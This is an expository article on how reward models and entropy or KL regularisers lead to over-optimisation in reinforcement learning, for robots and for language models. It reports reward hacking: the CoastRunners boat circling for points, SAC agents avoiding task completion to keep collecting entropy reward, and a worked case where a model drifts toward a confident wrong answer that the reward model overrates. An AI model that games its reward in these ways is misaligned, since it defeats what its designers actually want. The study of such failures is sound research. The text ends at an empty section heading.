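# Over-optimisation of proxy objectives in entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

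## Rewards, entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and large language models. Training adjusts the *policy*, a rule that usually gives a probability distribution over the possible actions in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the temperature of the room, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers often multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that early rewards count for more. The standard objective is to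 maximise the expected return.

Language models fit a simpler version of the same scheme. The prompt is the state, and researchers usually treat the complete answer as a single action with a single reward. This makes it a one-step problem, called a bandit problem, with no later states to plan for. A robot or video-game player faces a long chain of states that depend on earlier actions, and some of the problems with entropy terms arise only in this multi-step setting.

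### Proxy rewards and over-optimisation

The *true reward* is the quantity that designers want to maximise, but they usually cannot measure it during training. Training therefore maximises a measurable quantity in its place, the *proxy reward*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is the score given by a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's comparisons between answers to score new ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution of a mathematics problem. The result of this check is still a proxy, because a correct final number can follow from bad reasoning, but it is usually closer to the true reward than a reward model's score.

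OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that successfully maximised a poor proxy for its designers' goal. The company's researchers trained it on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. The game gives no direct reward for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its loop to their reappearance. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

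*Over-optimisation* occurs when further gains on the proxy come with losses on the true objective. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. An over-optimised model scores better on the proxy even on new examples, but the proxy is a flawed measure of the true objective. The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

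*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats a misspecified proxy as a measure that correlates with the true objective across some distribution of policies. Optimising the proxy should therefore help at first, then do harm once training reaches policies for which the correlation no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this pattern in language models, using a *gold reward* (the score of a separate reward model) in place of the true reward. The two most common ways to keep the policy from going too far are the entropy bonus and the KL penalty, which define "too far" differently.

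### The entropy bonus

*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a policy π in state s it is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over the actions a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of zero, and a policy that chooses evenly among n actions has the largest possible entropy, log n. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, an integral replaces the sum and the entropy can be negative.

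An *entropy bonus* is any term in the objective that favours higher entropy, weighted by a coefficient α. The best-known version in control is the maximum-entropy objective, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, wrote as the sum over time steps of

E[ r(s,a) + α H(π(·|s)) ].

As α goes to zero, this becomes the ordinary objective. With α above zero, the best policy keeps some randomness and gives equal probability to actions that are equally good. Haarnoja and colleagues also observed better exploration and faster learning in practice. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) lists other reasons to use the bonus, including that it stops the policy from collapsing onto one deterministic solution and makes it more robust to errors in the model of the environment. None of these reasons concerns a wrong reward.

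The effect of a given entropy coefficient α depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy under the ordinary objective unchanged, but changes the best policy under the maximum-entropy objective unless α is also multiplied by ten.

Algorithms also differ in where they include entropy. Some add it to the reward at every step, as an *entropy reward*. The value of a state then includes the entropy the agent expects to collect afterwards, and is called the *soft value*. Others use an *entropy cost*, which enters only the policy update at the current state and doesn't affect the values of future states. Both push the policy towards randomness in the current state, but only the entropy reward also encourages the agent to move to states where it can act randomly without losing much reward.

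### The KL penalty

A *KL penalty* measures distance from a particular policy, the *reference policy* π_ref. In language-model training this is most often the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ),

and the objective becomes the expected reward minus β times this divergence. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. Because the average runs over the new policy's own choices, the cost is heavy when the new policy often does what the reference policy almost never did, and light when it merely drops some of the reference policy's habits. It also compares the policies action by action. In a long task, small differences in action can add up to large differences in the *occupancy measure*, the discounted frequency with which a policy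 visits each state and action.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty into an early form of RLHF. They trained GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, against a reward model and subtracted β log(π/π_ref) from each answer's score, which averages to β times the KL divergence. They wrote that the term acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. Their third reason was that the penalty was part of the task when the model had to continue a passage in a given style. The raters judged only style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. According to Lambert, the penalty was still the most popular regulariser in RLHF in 2026.

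The two devices are closer relatives than they look. Let the reference policy be uniform, giving probability 1/n to each of n actions. Then

D(π ‖ uniform) = Σ π(a) log( n π(a) ) = log n − H(π).

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy chooses uniformly at random among the n actions. A policy's KL divergence from that reference is log n minus the policy's entropy. Since log n is the same for every policy, subtracting α times the divergence has the same effect on the choice of policy as adding α times the entropy. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) used this fact in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* to treat both cases at once, and *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents maximum-entropy learning as a special case of KL-regularised learning.

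An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards the uniform policy are equivalent up to a constant only if the policy does not control the number of steps. With n discrete actions, the penalty subtracts between zero and α log n from the reward at every step, whereas the bonus adds an amount in the same range. If an agent can prolong the episode, the penalty discourages it from doing so and the bonus encourages it. This matters for language models, which determine when their answers end. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) point out in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that a model can raise its entropy term by producing longer answers, and they divided the term by answer length to remove that incentive.

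A uniform reference policy is a reasonable default for a robot arm with a few joints, but a poor one for text. GPT-2 builds its output from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words and word fragments. The uniform policy over a 24-token continuation, the length that Ziegler and colleagues used, has an entropy of about 260 nats and produces gibberish. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* argues more generally that a uniform reference is hard to justify when the action space is large.

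### The best policy in a one-step problem

For a one-step problem, a short calculation gives the exact optimum. With a KL penalty, the best policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where y is an answer, r(y) is its reward and Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With an entropy bonus π_ref is constant and drops out, leaving π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)/α).

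Schulman and colleagues prove this by comparing an arbitrary policy π with the proposed optimum, here π_opt. The logarithm of π_opt(y) is log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Putting that into the definition of D(π ‖ π_opt), multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E[r] − β D(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β D(π ‖ π_opt).

The left side is the objective. On the right, only the last term depends on π. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the right side is largest when that term is zero, which happens when π equals π_opt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) instead derive the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier for the condition that probabilities sum to one.

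Under the optimal KL-regularised policy, the odds of one answer against another are their odds under the reference policy multiplied by exp of the reward difference divided by β, the KL penalty coefficient. A one-point reward advantage multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.25. As β grows without limit, the policy approaches the reference policy. As β shrinks to zero, it concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the reference policy can produce. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

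A language model has too many possible answers to list, so training cannot compute π_opt directly. The algorithm instead samples some answers, scores them and adjusts the policy slightly. These updates tend to move the policy towards π_opt, but a run may stop well short of it. In problems with many steps, a similar formula holds in each state, with an action's long-run value, including future penalties or bonuses, replacing its immediate reward.

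### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a language model can answer a question in only three ways. Answer A is correct, B is a polite evasion, and C is fluent, confident and wrong, but the reward model overrates it. The proxy rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 2, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −2. Before reinforcement learning, the model is the reference policy and gives these answers with probabilities 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01, so its expected true reward is 0.30 × 1 + 0.69 × 0 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.28.

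With a KL penalty of β = 1, the formula multiplies the three reference probabilities by e, 1 and e², which gives 0.815, 0.690 and 0.074. Dividing by their sum, 1.579, gives probabilities of 0.516, 0.437 and 0.047. The expected true reward is 0.516 − 2 × 0.047, or about 0.42. This is higher than under the reference policy, so training against the flawed proxy has helped. The following table shows the results of the same calculation for other settings.

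| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30, 0.69, 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.52, 0.44, 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.8 | 0.56, 0.37, 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.64, 0.20, 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
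| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 0.35, 0.01, 0.64 | 1.62 | −0.92 | 0.72 | 2.64 |
| Entropy bonus, very large α | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus, α = 1 | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 | 1.58 | −1.09 | 0.83 | 2.56 |

As the KL penalty weakens, the expected proxy reward rises with each row for β. The expected true reward rises to a peak near β = 0.8 and then falls, and below about β = 0.47 the trained policy is worse than the untrained one. The true reward rises and then falls because probability moves at first mostly from B to A, and later towards C. C starts with so little probability that even a large multiplier leaves it rare at first, but its probability relative to A's rises throughout. C is initially thirty times less likely than A, and its one-point lead on the proxy makes it the more likely of the two once β drops below about 0.29.

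With the entropy bonus there is no such peak. As α grows, the policy approaches ignoring the reward and picking at random, and its score approaches −0.33. Every finite α scores below that limit, while the untrained model scores 0.28.

The correlation between the two rewards explains this. When answers are sampled from the reference policy, the correlation is about +0.68, because nearly every answer is A or B and the proxy ranks those two correctly. When they are sampled from a uniform policy, C appears a third of the time and the correlation is about −0.65. For policies of this exponential form, as 1/β or 1/α increases, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy. Starting from the reference policy, that rate is positive until β falls to about 0.8. Starting from the uniform policy, it is negative from the outset.

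Monitoring entropy would not even reveal the problem here. At β = 0.25 the policy gives the harmful answer 64 per cent of the time, but its entropy is still 0.72 nats, higher than the 0.66 nats of the harmless reference policy.

The two regularisers protect against different problems. A KL penalty suppresses actions that the reference policy rarely takes, so it helps against a bad proxy to the extent that the proxy's worst errors are on those actions. It suppresses rare good answers just as strongly. If C had been a good answer with a true reward of 2, the penalty at β = 1 would still have kept its probability below 5 per cent. An entropy bonus helps prevent the policy from settling too early on one action, which is useful when the reward is sound and the difficulty is finding the best behaviour, but it carries no information about which actions are harmful.

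These illustrative numbers were chosen so that the reference policy is sensible and the reward model's worst mistake is rare, neither of which is guaranteed in practice. There is some evidence that the contrast carries over to real training, at least in small language models. Çağatan and Akgün trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise text. At a learning rate that works well for KL-penalised training, the runs with an entropy bonus over-optimised, whatever the coefficient. They ran each setting only once, so the differences between model sizes may be noise.

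This leaves two questions. The first is whether training can push the entropy term too far, so that an agent gathers entropy at the expense of its task. This could happen because the entropy term is also a proxy: designers add it to encourage exploration or robustness and seldom value randomness for itself. The second is whether regularisation limits over-optimisation when the reward itself is wrong, or only helps when someone happens to choose the right strength. In the three-answer problem, β = 0.8 beats the reference policy and β = 0.25 performs very badly, but an engineer who can see only the proxy reward would prefer 0.25.

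## When control agents collect entropy instead of doing the task

Simulated robots and small test problems are well suited to detecting over-optimisation of an entropy term, because researchers can measure the return directly and, in most of these tasks, treat it as the true objective. A poor return is then due to the entropy term or the training process, not a flawed reward. Most of the work concerns Haarnoja and colleagues' soft actor-critic (SAC), a maximum-entropy algorithm that uses entropy in two places.

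### Where entropy enters soft actor-critic

SAC trains two kinds of network. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates Q(s,a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The critic learns from stored transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. For each transition the algorithm samples a next action a′ from the current policy and moves Q(s,a) towards the target

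r + γ [ Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ].

The actor then changes so as to raise the average, over its own actions, of

Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s).

The average of −log π is the entropy, so both formulas contain an entropy bonus. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) named the actor's term the entropy cost and the critic's term the entropy reward.

Only the entropy reward credits an action for the states it leads to. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind Your Entropy* that SAC's critic counts the task reward from the current step onwards and entropy from the next.

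SACLite, an algorithm by Yu and colleagues, deletes α log π(a′|s′) from the critic's target, which removes the entropy reward but keeps the entropy cost. Their other variant, SACZero, keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its moving average, so the reward averages about zero.

### Agents that avoid finishing

Yu and colleagues first tried the three algorithms on a chain of five nodes, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts at node 0 and has 50 steps to reach node 4, where the episode ends. Each step at any other node gives a reward of −0.05, so the best policy is to go straight to node 4. An action is a number between −1 and 1, and only values of 0.8 or more move the agent to the right.

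A uniform policy over this interval has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. At α = 0.2 it earns an entropy reward of about 0.14 per step, which leaves a net reward of 0.09 after the 0.05 penalty. Reaching node 4 ends the episode and stops this reward, because SAC assigns zero value to everything afterwards. A uniform policy moves right only one time in ten, so it would take about 9,200 steps on average to reach node 4.

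With α fixed at 0.2, SAC made hardly any progress in nine runs with different random seeds, while SACLite and SACZero learned the task with the same settings. When α was adjusted automatically during training, SAC eventually reached node 4 every time, but it needed more experience than SACLite and SACZero. The incentive to stay disappears once the entropy reward falls below 0.05 per step, which for a uniform policy means an α below about 0.07.

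Yu and colleagues call this effect *reward inflation*, and it can also work in reverse. A uniform policy over an interval of length 0.5 has an entropy of −0.69 nats, so every step carries a penalty. The agent then gains by ending the episode early, even if its task is to stay alive. When the researchers changed the chain so that node 4 no longer ended the episode, all three algorithms did equally well, because the agent now collected entropy wherever it went.

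BipedalWalker is a less artificial example. A simulated two-legged robot earns up to 300 points for walking to the far end of a track. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the episode ends. Yu and colleagues found that the robot began doing the splits just after one million steps of training with SAC. In that position it neither moved forward nor fell, so the episode ran to its limit of 1,600 steps and the robot kept collecting entropy reward. The entropy reward faded at about 1.2 million training steps as α fell, but the robot was still doing the splits at two million. Robots trained with SACLite and SACZero also did the splits, but soon stopped.

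In the chain with a fixed α, the agent fails even at convergence because avoiding node 4 is the best policy under the objective that SAC maximises, so further training cannot help. The walker's failure occurs during training. Its objective had almost returned to the ordinary one by two million steps, but the robot was still stuck in behaviour it had learned in an earlier phase. A different schedule for α or more training might fix this.

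Yu and colleagues then compared the algorithms on 26 tasks, including the walker. SACLite generally matched or beat SAC. Some of the largest gaps appeared in tasks where a robot arm must push a box or pick it up, although these tasks have no early ending and therefore no reward inflation. The researchers offered two explanations: the critic's targets shift whenever α changes, which makes them harder to learn, and the entropy reward may draw the agent towards behaviour unrelated to the task. On the pushing task, SACZero matched SACLite, which suggests that shifting targets caused the gap, because subtracting the average removes most of the shift. On the pick-up task, SACZero came between the other two, so both explanations probably apply.

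The three algorithms performed similarly on Hopper, Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, four standard locomotion tasks that Haarnoja and colleagues had used to establish SAC. Anyone who tested only on these tasks would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the entropy reward.

### A small problem with the wrong optimum

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, focused on failures at convergence. In their smallest example the agent cannot prolong the episode, so reward inflation plays no part. The agent chooses two numbers in sequence, each between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad state. In the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other gives −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1. The best policy is to go to the good state and then choose a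 number close to zero.

The soft value of each state follows from the one-step formula for the best entropy-regularised policy. The highest attainable sum of reward and entropy bonus is α log Z, where Z is now the integral of exp(payoff/α) over all actions. At α = 1, and ignoring the discount, the two values are

good state: log( 0.2 e¹ + 1.8 e⁻²⁰ ) ≈ log 0.2 + 1 ≈ −0.61,

bad state: log( 2 e⁻¹ ) = log 2 − 1 ≈ −0.31.

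At α = 1, the bad state has the higher soft value. The agent can act completely at random there, but in the good state it must confine itself to a tenth of the range. The bad state's entropy is therefore higher by log 10, or 2.30 nats, which outweighs the good state's payoff advantage of 2. The good state has the higher soft value when 2.30α is less than 2, or α is below about 0.87.

An exact maximum-entropy policy would go to the bad state about 57 per cent of the time and earn −0.15 on average, out of a possible 1. SAC did worse, ending almost every episode with −1. Its policy is a single bell-shaped curve, which cannot easily be split between two regions, and the curve settled in the middle of the range that leads to the bad state. Zhang and colleagues also ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, without an entropy bonus, and it learned the correct first choice.

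Without the entropy reward, the agent in this example would favour the good state. With the entropy cost alone, the critic would value the good state at about 1 and the bad state at −1, so at α = 1 the agent would choose the good state about 88 per cent of the time and earn 0.76 on average. It would still lose some reward by acting randomly.

### Planting the same trap in other problems

Zhang and colleagues generalised the example into a construction that they call an entropic bifurcation extension. It starts from any decision problem with continuous actions and a state s in that problem. Between s and each possible next state s′, the construction inserts an intermediate state. There, actions in one interval lead on to s′, while actions in a second interval end the episode with some chosen payoff. The soft value of the intermediate state is

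α log( L₁ exp(Q₁/α) + L₂ exp(Q₂/α) ),

where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two intervals, Q₁ is the value of continuing and Q₂ is the value of stopping. Longer intervals raise this number and shorter ones lower it. By choosing the lengths and the final payoff, one can give the intermediate state any soft value at all.

This is enough to control the policy at s. The best maximum-entropy policy there is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), so to produce some target policy π̃ the construction needs

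Q(s,a) = α log π̃(a|s) + v

for a constant v. Averaging Q over π̃ and adding α times the entropy gives exactly v, which is therefore the soft value of s. If v equals the soft value that s had originally, the states that lead to s are unaffected. An agent that ignores entropy always takes the interval that continues, provided that stopping pays less. A small extra reward of (1 − γ)V(s′), where V(s′) is the value of the next state, compensates it for the added step, so its best policy stays the same.

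According to the resulting theorem, the extension can make the best maximum-entropy policy follow any distribution over actions at s without changing the policy at the other original states. Applying the extension at every state produces a problem in which the best maximum-entropy policy earns only as much as the worst policy in the original problem, while the ordinary optimal policy keeps its full value.

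The theorem's new states come before the next states, so they cannot separate two actions that have the same reward and the same consequences. The interval lengths and payoffs also depend on α, so a trap built for one value may fail at a smaller one, as the one in the toy problem does when α is below 0.87. Most importantly, the theorem proves that bad cases exist but does not show how often they occur in real control tasks.

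### How much return entropy can cost

If the agent has a finite number of actions, |A|, the damage has a limit. Let J(π) be the expected discounted return of a policy and S(π) its expected discounted total of entropy. Entropy at a single step lies between 0 and log|A|, so S(π) lies between 0 and log|A|/(1 − γ). Let π* be the policy with the highest return and π_α the policy with the highest J + αS. Then

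J(π*) ≤ J(π*) + αS(π*) ≤ J(π_α) + αS(π_α) ≤ J(π_α) + α log|A|/(1 − γ).

The first inequality holds because entropy over a finite set is never negative. The second holds because π_α maximises the combined objective, and the third uses the upper bound on S. Subtracting J(π_α) shows that the return of π_α is at most α log|A|/(1 − γ) below the optimal return.

This guarantee can be too loose to be useful in long tasks. In a version of the five-node chain with two actions, left and right, it allows a loss of up to 13.9 at α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99. An agent that never finishes loses a little under 5, so the guarantee does not rule out complete failure.

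*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves the same kind of bound for a KL penalty, then a sharper one that depends on a gap Δ, the smallest loss in long-run return from any suboptimal action. As α shrinks, the loss from regularisation falls like exp(−Δ/α) multiplied by a power of 1/α, and the paper proves a lower bound that matches except for the power. The loss falls this quickly because a softmax policy chooses a suboptimal action with odds of roughly exp(−Δ/α), which become tiny once α is well below Δ.

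But the power of 1/α matters in practice. With a uniform reference policy, its exponent in the upper bound can be as large as log|A|/(1 − γ), which is 69 for two actions and γ = 0.99. If Δ is 0.5, the exponential factor outweighs this power only once α falls to about 0.001. The result also concerns a KL penalty, so it does not directly apply to an entropy bonus in tasks where the agent can end the episode.

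Neither result covers continuous actions, which most robots use. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be arbitrarily negative, so the first inequality in the proof fails. In the toy problem, suppose the successful interval in the good state has length w instead of 0.2. At α = 1, the agent then prefers the bad state whenever that state's reward exceeds 1 − log(2/w). This threshold is −1.3 for w = 0.2 and −5.9 for w = 0.002. The agent accepts a worse alternative as the good outcome requires more precision, and no bound holds for every w if the penalty for a miss is large enough.

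The entropy of a continuous action also depends on its units. Measuring a steering angle in degrees instead of radians adds about 4 nats to the entropy of the same behaviour. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) examines a related problem in PPO, where programs often sample an action from an unbounded bell curve and then force it into the permitted range. If the program measures entropy before forcing the action into range, the entropy bonus can widen the curve without constraining where its centre lies relative to the limits. SAC instead measures entropy after squashing the action into the range.

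### Vehicles, quadrotors and a quadruped

To test whether the effect occurs in realistic control, Zhang and colleagues compared SAC, with α fixed at 0.2, and PPO on three simulated machines: a wheeled vehicle that had to follow a curved track at high speed, a quadrotor that had to follow a simple path, and a four-legged robot with eight joints. PPO did better on all three over five random seeds. The contrast was sharpest on the quadrotor, where SAC learned well when it controlled only overall thrust and pitch but always failed when it had to set the speeds of all four rotors.

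The researchers then trained a second critic on the data SAC had collected, without the entropy reward. At a moment when the vehicle was about to leave the track, the second critic gave high values only to a small region of actions that steered back and braked. SAC's own critic gave high values to a much broader region, and the centre of SAC's policy steered the vehicle further off course. PPO's action fell within the second critic's small high-value region.

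Comparing SAC with PPO gives only weak evidence that entropy caused the problem, because SAC reuses old experience while PPO learns from fresh experience, and the two had different learning rates and batch sizes. A modified algorithm, SAC-AdaEnt, provides a better test because it changes only SAC's use of entropy. For each state in an update, it samples several actions and scores them with both the soft critic and the plain critic. If the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores falls below a threshold, the actor learns from the plain critic. Otherwise it learns from the soft critic, as in standard SAC. The entropy term always stays in the actor's objective, so in states where SAC-AdaEnt uses the plain critic, it does what SACLite does everywhere.

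Zhang and colleagues also applied the switch to soft Q-learning, an older maximum-entropy method. The table gives mean returns, where higher is better, and their standard deviations.

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, self-adjusting α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
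| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with the switch | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

The quadrotor result for SAC is fairly convincing, because the switch roughly halved the shortfall and made the runs much more consistent. On the vehicle, the average improved by about 750, but the standard deviations are about as large, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers present SAC-AdaEnt as a diagnostic and not as a practical algorithm, since comparing the two sets of values properly becomes unrealistic with many action dimensions. Their tables do not include SACLite, so they do not show whether switching state by state is better than dropping the entropy reward altogether.

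It is also unclear whether training had converged when these robots failed. Zhang and colleagues interpret the failures that way, and the value maps are consistent with this, but a neural network with limited training can produce the same maps if it gets stuck before converging. Adjusting α automatically raised the average return on the vehicle and lowered it on the quadrotor, but did not bring SAC up to PPO's level on either.

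### When the distortion helps

SAC beat PPO on three tasks in the same paper, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its advantage to the same distortion of values. In Obstacle2D, an agent must reach a goal behind a wall. Moving straight ahead brings an immediate reward for progress, while hitting the wall carries a 200-point penalty. PPO's agent settled in front of the wall, and its policy became steadily less random until it no longer tried the moves that would have taken it around the end. SAC's soft critic gave high values to actions near both ends of the wall, and its agent got past.

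Acrobot is a two-link arm that must swing upright and stay there using a motor at its elbow. SAC and PPO both learned the swing, but PPO's policy narrowed too early and the arm kept falling back. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, SAC learned at one stage to lean forward. The plain critic assigned this risky move a lower value than steadier poses, given what the robot could do at the time. An optimiser following those values would not have chosen the lean, which led to faster hopping and higher returns as training went on.

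PPO had no entropy bonus of any kind in these runs, so they show that some form of entropy helps, but not that it has to be the entropy reward. SAC-AdaEnt kept most of the benefit. It scored 501.5 against SAC's 502.0 on Obstacle2D, and its average was slightly better than SAC's on Acrobot and slightly worse on Hopper. Yu and colleagues had also found little difference between SAC and SACLite on Hopper.

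Entropy can help even when the agent doesn't need to explore. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) studied a five-by-five grid with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. They calculated the gradient exactly, which removed both sampling noise and the need to explore. About 25 per cent of starting points led to the smaller reward. Adding entropy to the reward and gradually withdrawing it reduced that share to zero. Without entropy, the two solutions lay on flat regions separated by a valley of poor policies, so small changes to an inferior policy brought no improvement. Making the policy more random smoothed the valley and connected the two solutions.

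Ahmed and colleagues then trained simulated robots with different fixed amounts of randomness in their actions and scored them with the randomness switched off. In Hopper and Walker2d, the more random policies learned faster and reached final returns two to eight times those of the least random ones, and the best learning rate was ten times higher at the highest randomness setting than at the lowest. In HalfCheetah, the amount of randomness made little difference to the final result. Because they ran only five seeds per setting, the researchers advise against drawing fine distinctions, but the contrast between HalfCheetah and the other two robots is large. They set the randomness directly, without any entropy reward, so the benefit again does not depend on rewarding the agent for entropy in future states.

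### Keeping entropy in the actor only

Later work mostly supports the recommendation to keep the entropy cost and treat the entropy reward with caution. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) examines why a version of SAC for discrete actions does badly on Atari games. Removing entropy from the critic while leaving it in the actor greatly improved the results on 20 games with five seeds each. The new version scored 0.92 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, compared with 0.78 for DQN, a standard algorithm for these games.

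The entropy reward was harmful mainly when α was self-adjusting. When Asad and colleagues fixed α at a value tuned separately for each game, the algorithm could do well with or without entropy in the critic. They recommend dropping entropy from the critic to avoid this tuning. Removing it from the actor as well brought the score down to about zero, so the algorithm still needed entropy in the actor. Some of their other algorithms scored up to 1.12 without any entropy, but these limited how far each update could move the policy from the previous one, and took ten update steps where the basic version took one.

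*Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026), on training agents from camera images, reports a similar experience from trying entropy in both places. The best choice varied by task, but entropy in the actor, combined with a level of exploration that does not depend on the state, generally worked well and was easier to tune. Changing what the critic predicts may matter less. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) tested critics that estimate how much better an action is than the policy's average, with entropy included, and found that they improved neither the return nor the robustness of SAC compared with ordinary soft Q-values.

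The strongest evidence for keeping the entropy reward comes from Zhan and colleagues. They trained one critic on the task reward and another on future entropy, and combined the two only when updating the actor. Changing α therefore no longer shifts either critic's targets, which deals with one of the two problems that Yu and colleagues identified. They also set a budget for total entropy over a whole trajectory, whereas SAC uses a fixed target for average entropy at each step. Over five runs per task, their algorithm averaged 8,640 on Ant, against 7,086 for the maximum-entropy algorithm they built on. It averaged 12,542 against 10,829 on Humanoid, and 7,780 against 6,424 on Walker2d.

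Part of that gain may come from using less entropy. Zhan and colleagues chose a much tighter entropy budget for Humanoid and Walker2d than for the other tasks, because those robots tend to fall over when their actions are too random. The improvement on Ant is better evidence for the separate critics because it came with the ordinary budget, although the experiment changed both the critics and the form of the budget at once.

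## Entropy terms in the training of language models

In control tasks, the entropy reward caused most of the problems. Language-model training usually omits this reward and keeps only an entropy cost, but even that often fails to help and sometimes severely degrades the model.

To study entropy in text, researchers treat each token, rather than the whole answer, as an action. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the reward usually comes only at the end. Yang, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) that adding a token to a text involves no chance, so all the randomness comes from the policy. Researchers compute the entropy H over the whole vocabulary at each position and usually report the average for a batch of answers. Entropy can be low even before reinforcement learning starts. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for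 Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports 0.37 nats for its model at that stage, the same as for a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

### Why RLVR tends to lower entropy

Many researchers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

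What this does to entropy follows from a short calculation. A language model gives each token v a score z(v), called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities proportional to exp(z(v)). If an update changes the logits by small amounts dz(v), each probability changes by π(v) times the difference between dz(v) and its average. Substituting this into the definition of entropy gives

dH = −Cov( log π(v), dz(v) ),

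with the covariance taken over tokens drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the update favours tokens that were already likely, and rises when it favours unlikely ones. Suppose a position has two options with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and therefore an entropy of 0.50 nats. Raising the first logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy by 0.022 nats, and raising the second by 0.1 adds about as much.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains entropy collapse through the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. A model that can already solve some problems tends to write its correct answers with tokens to which it already assigns high probability, and rewarding those answers makes these tokens even more likely. The paper proposes two remedies that act only on the small share of tokens with the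 highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov keeps them but adds a penalty for moving away from the pre-update policy.

### The fitted relation between entropy and accuracy

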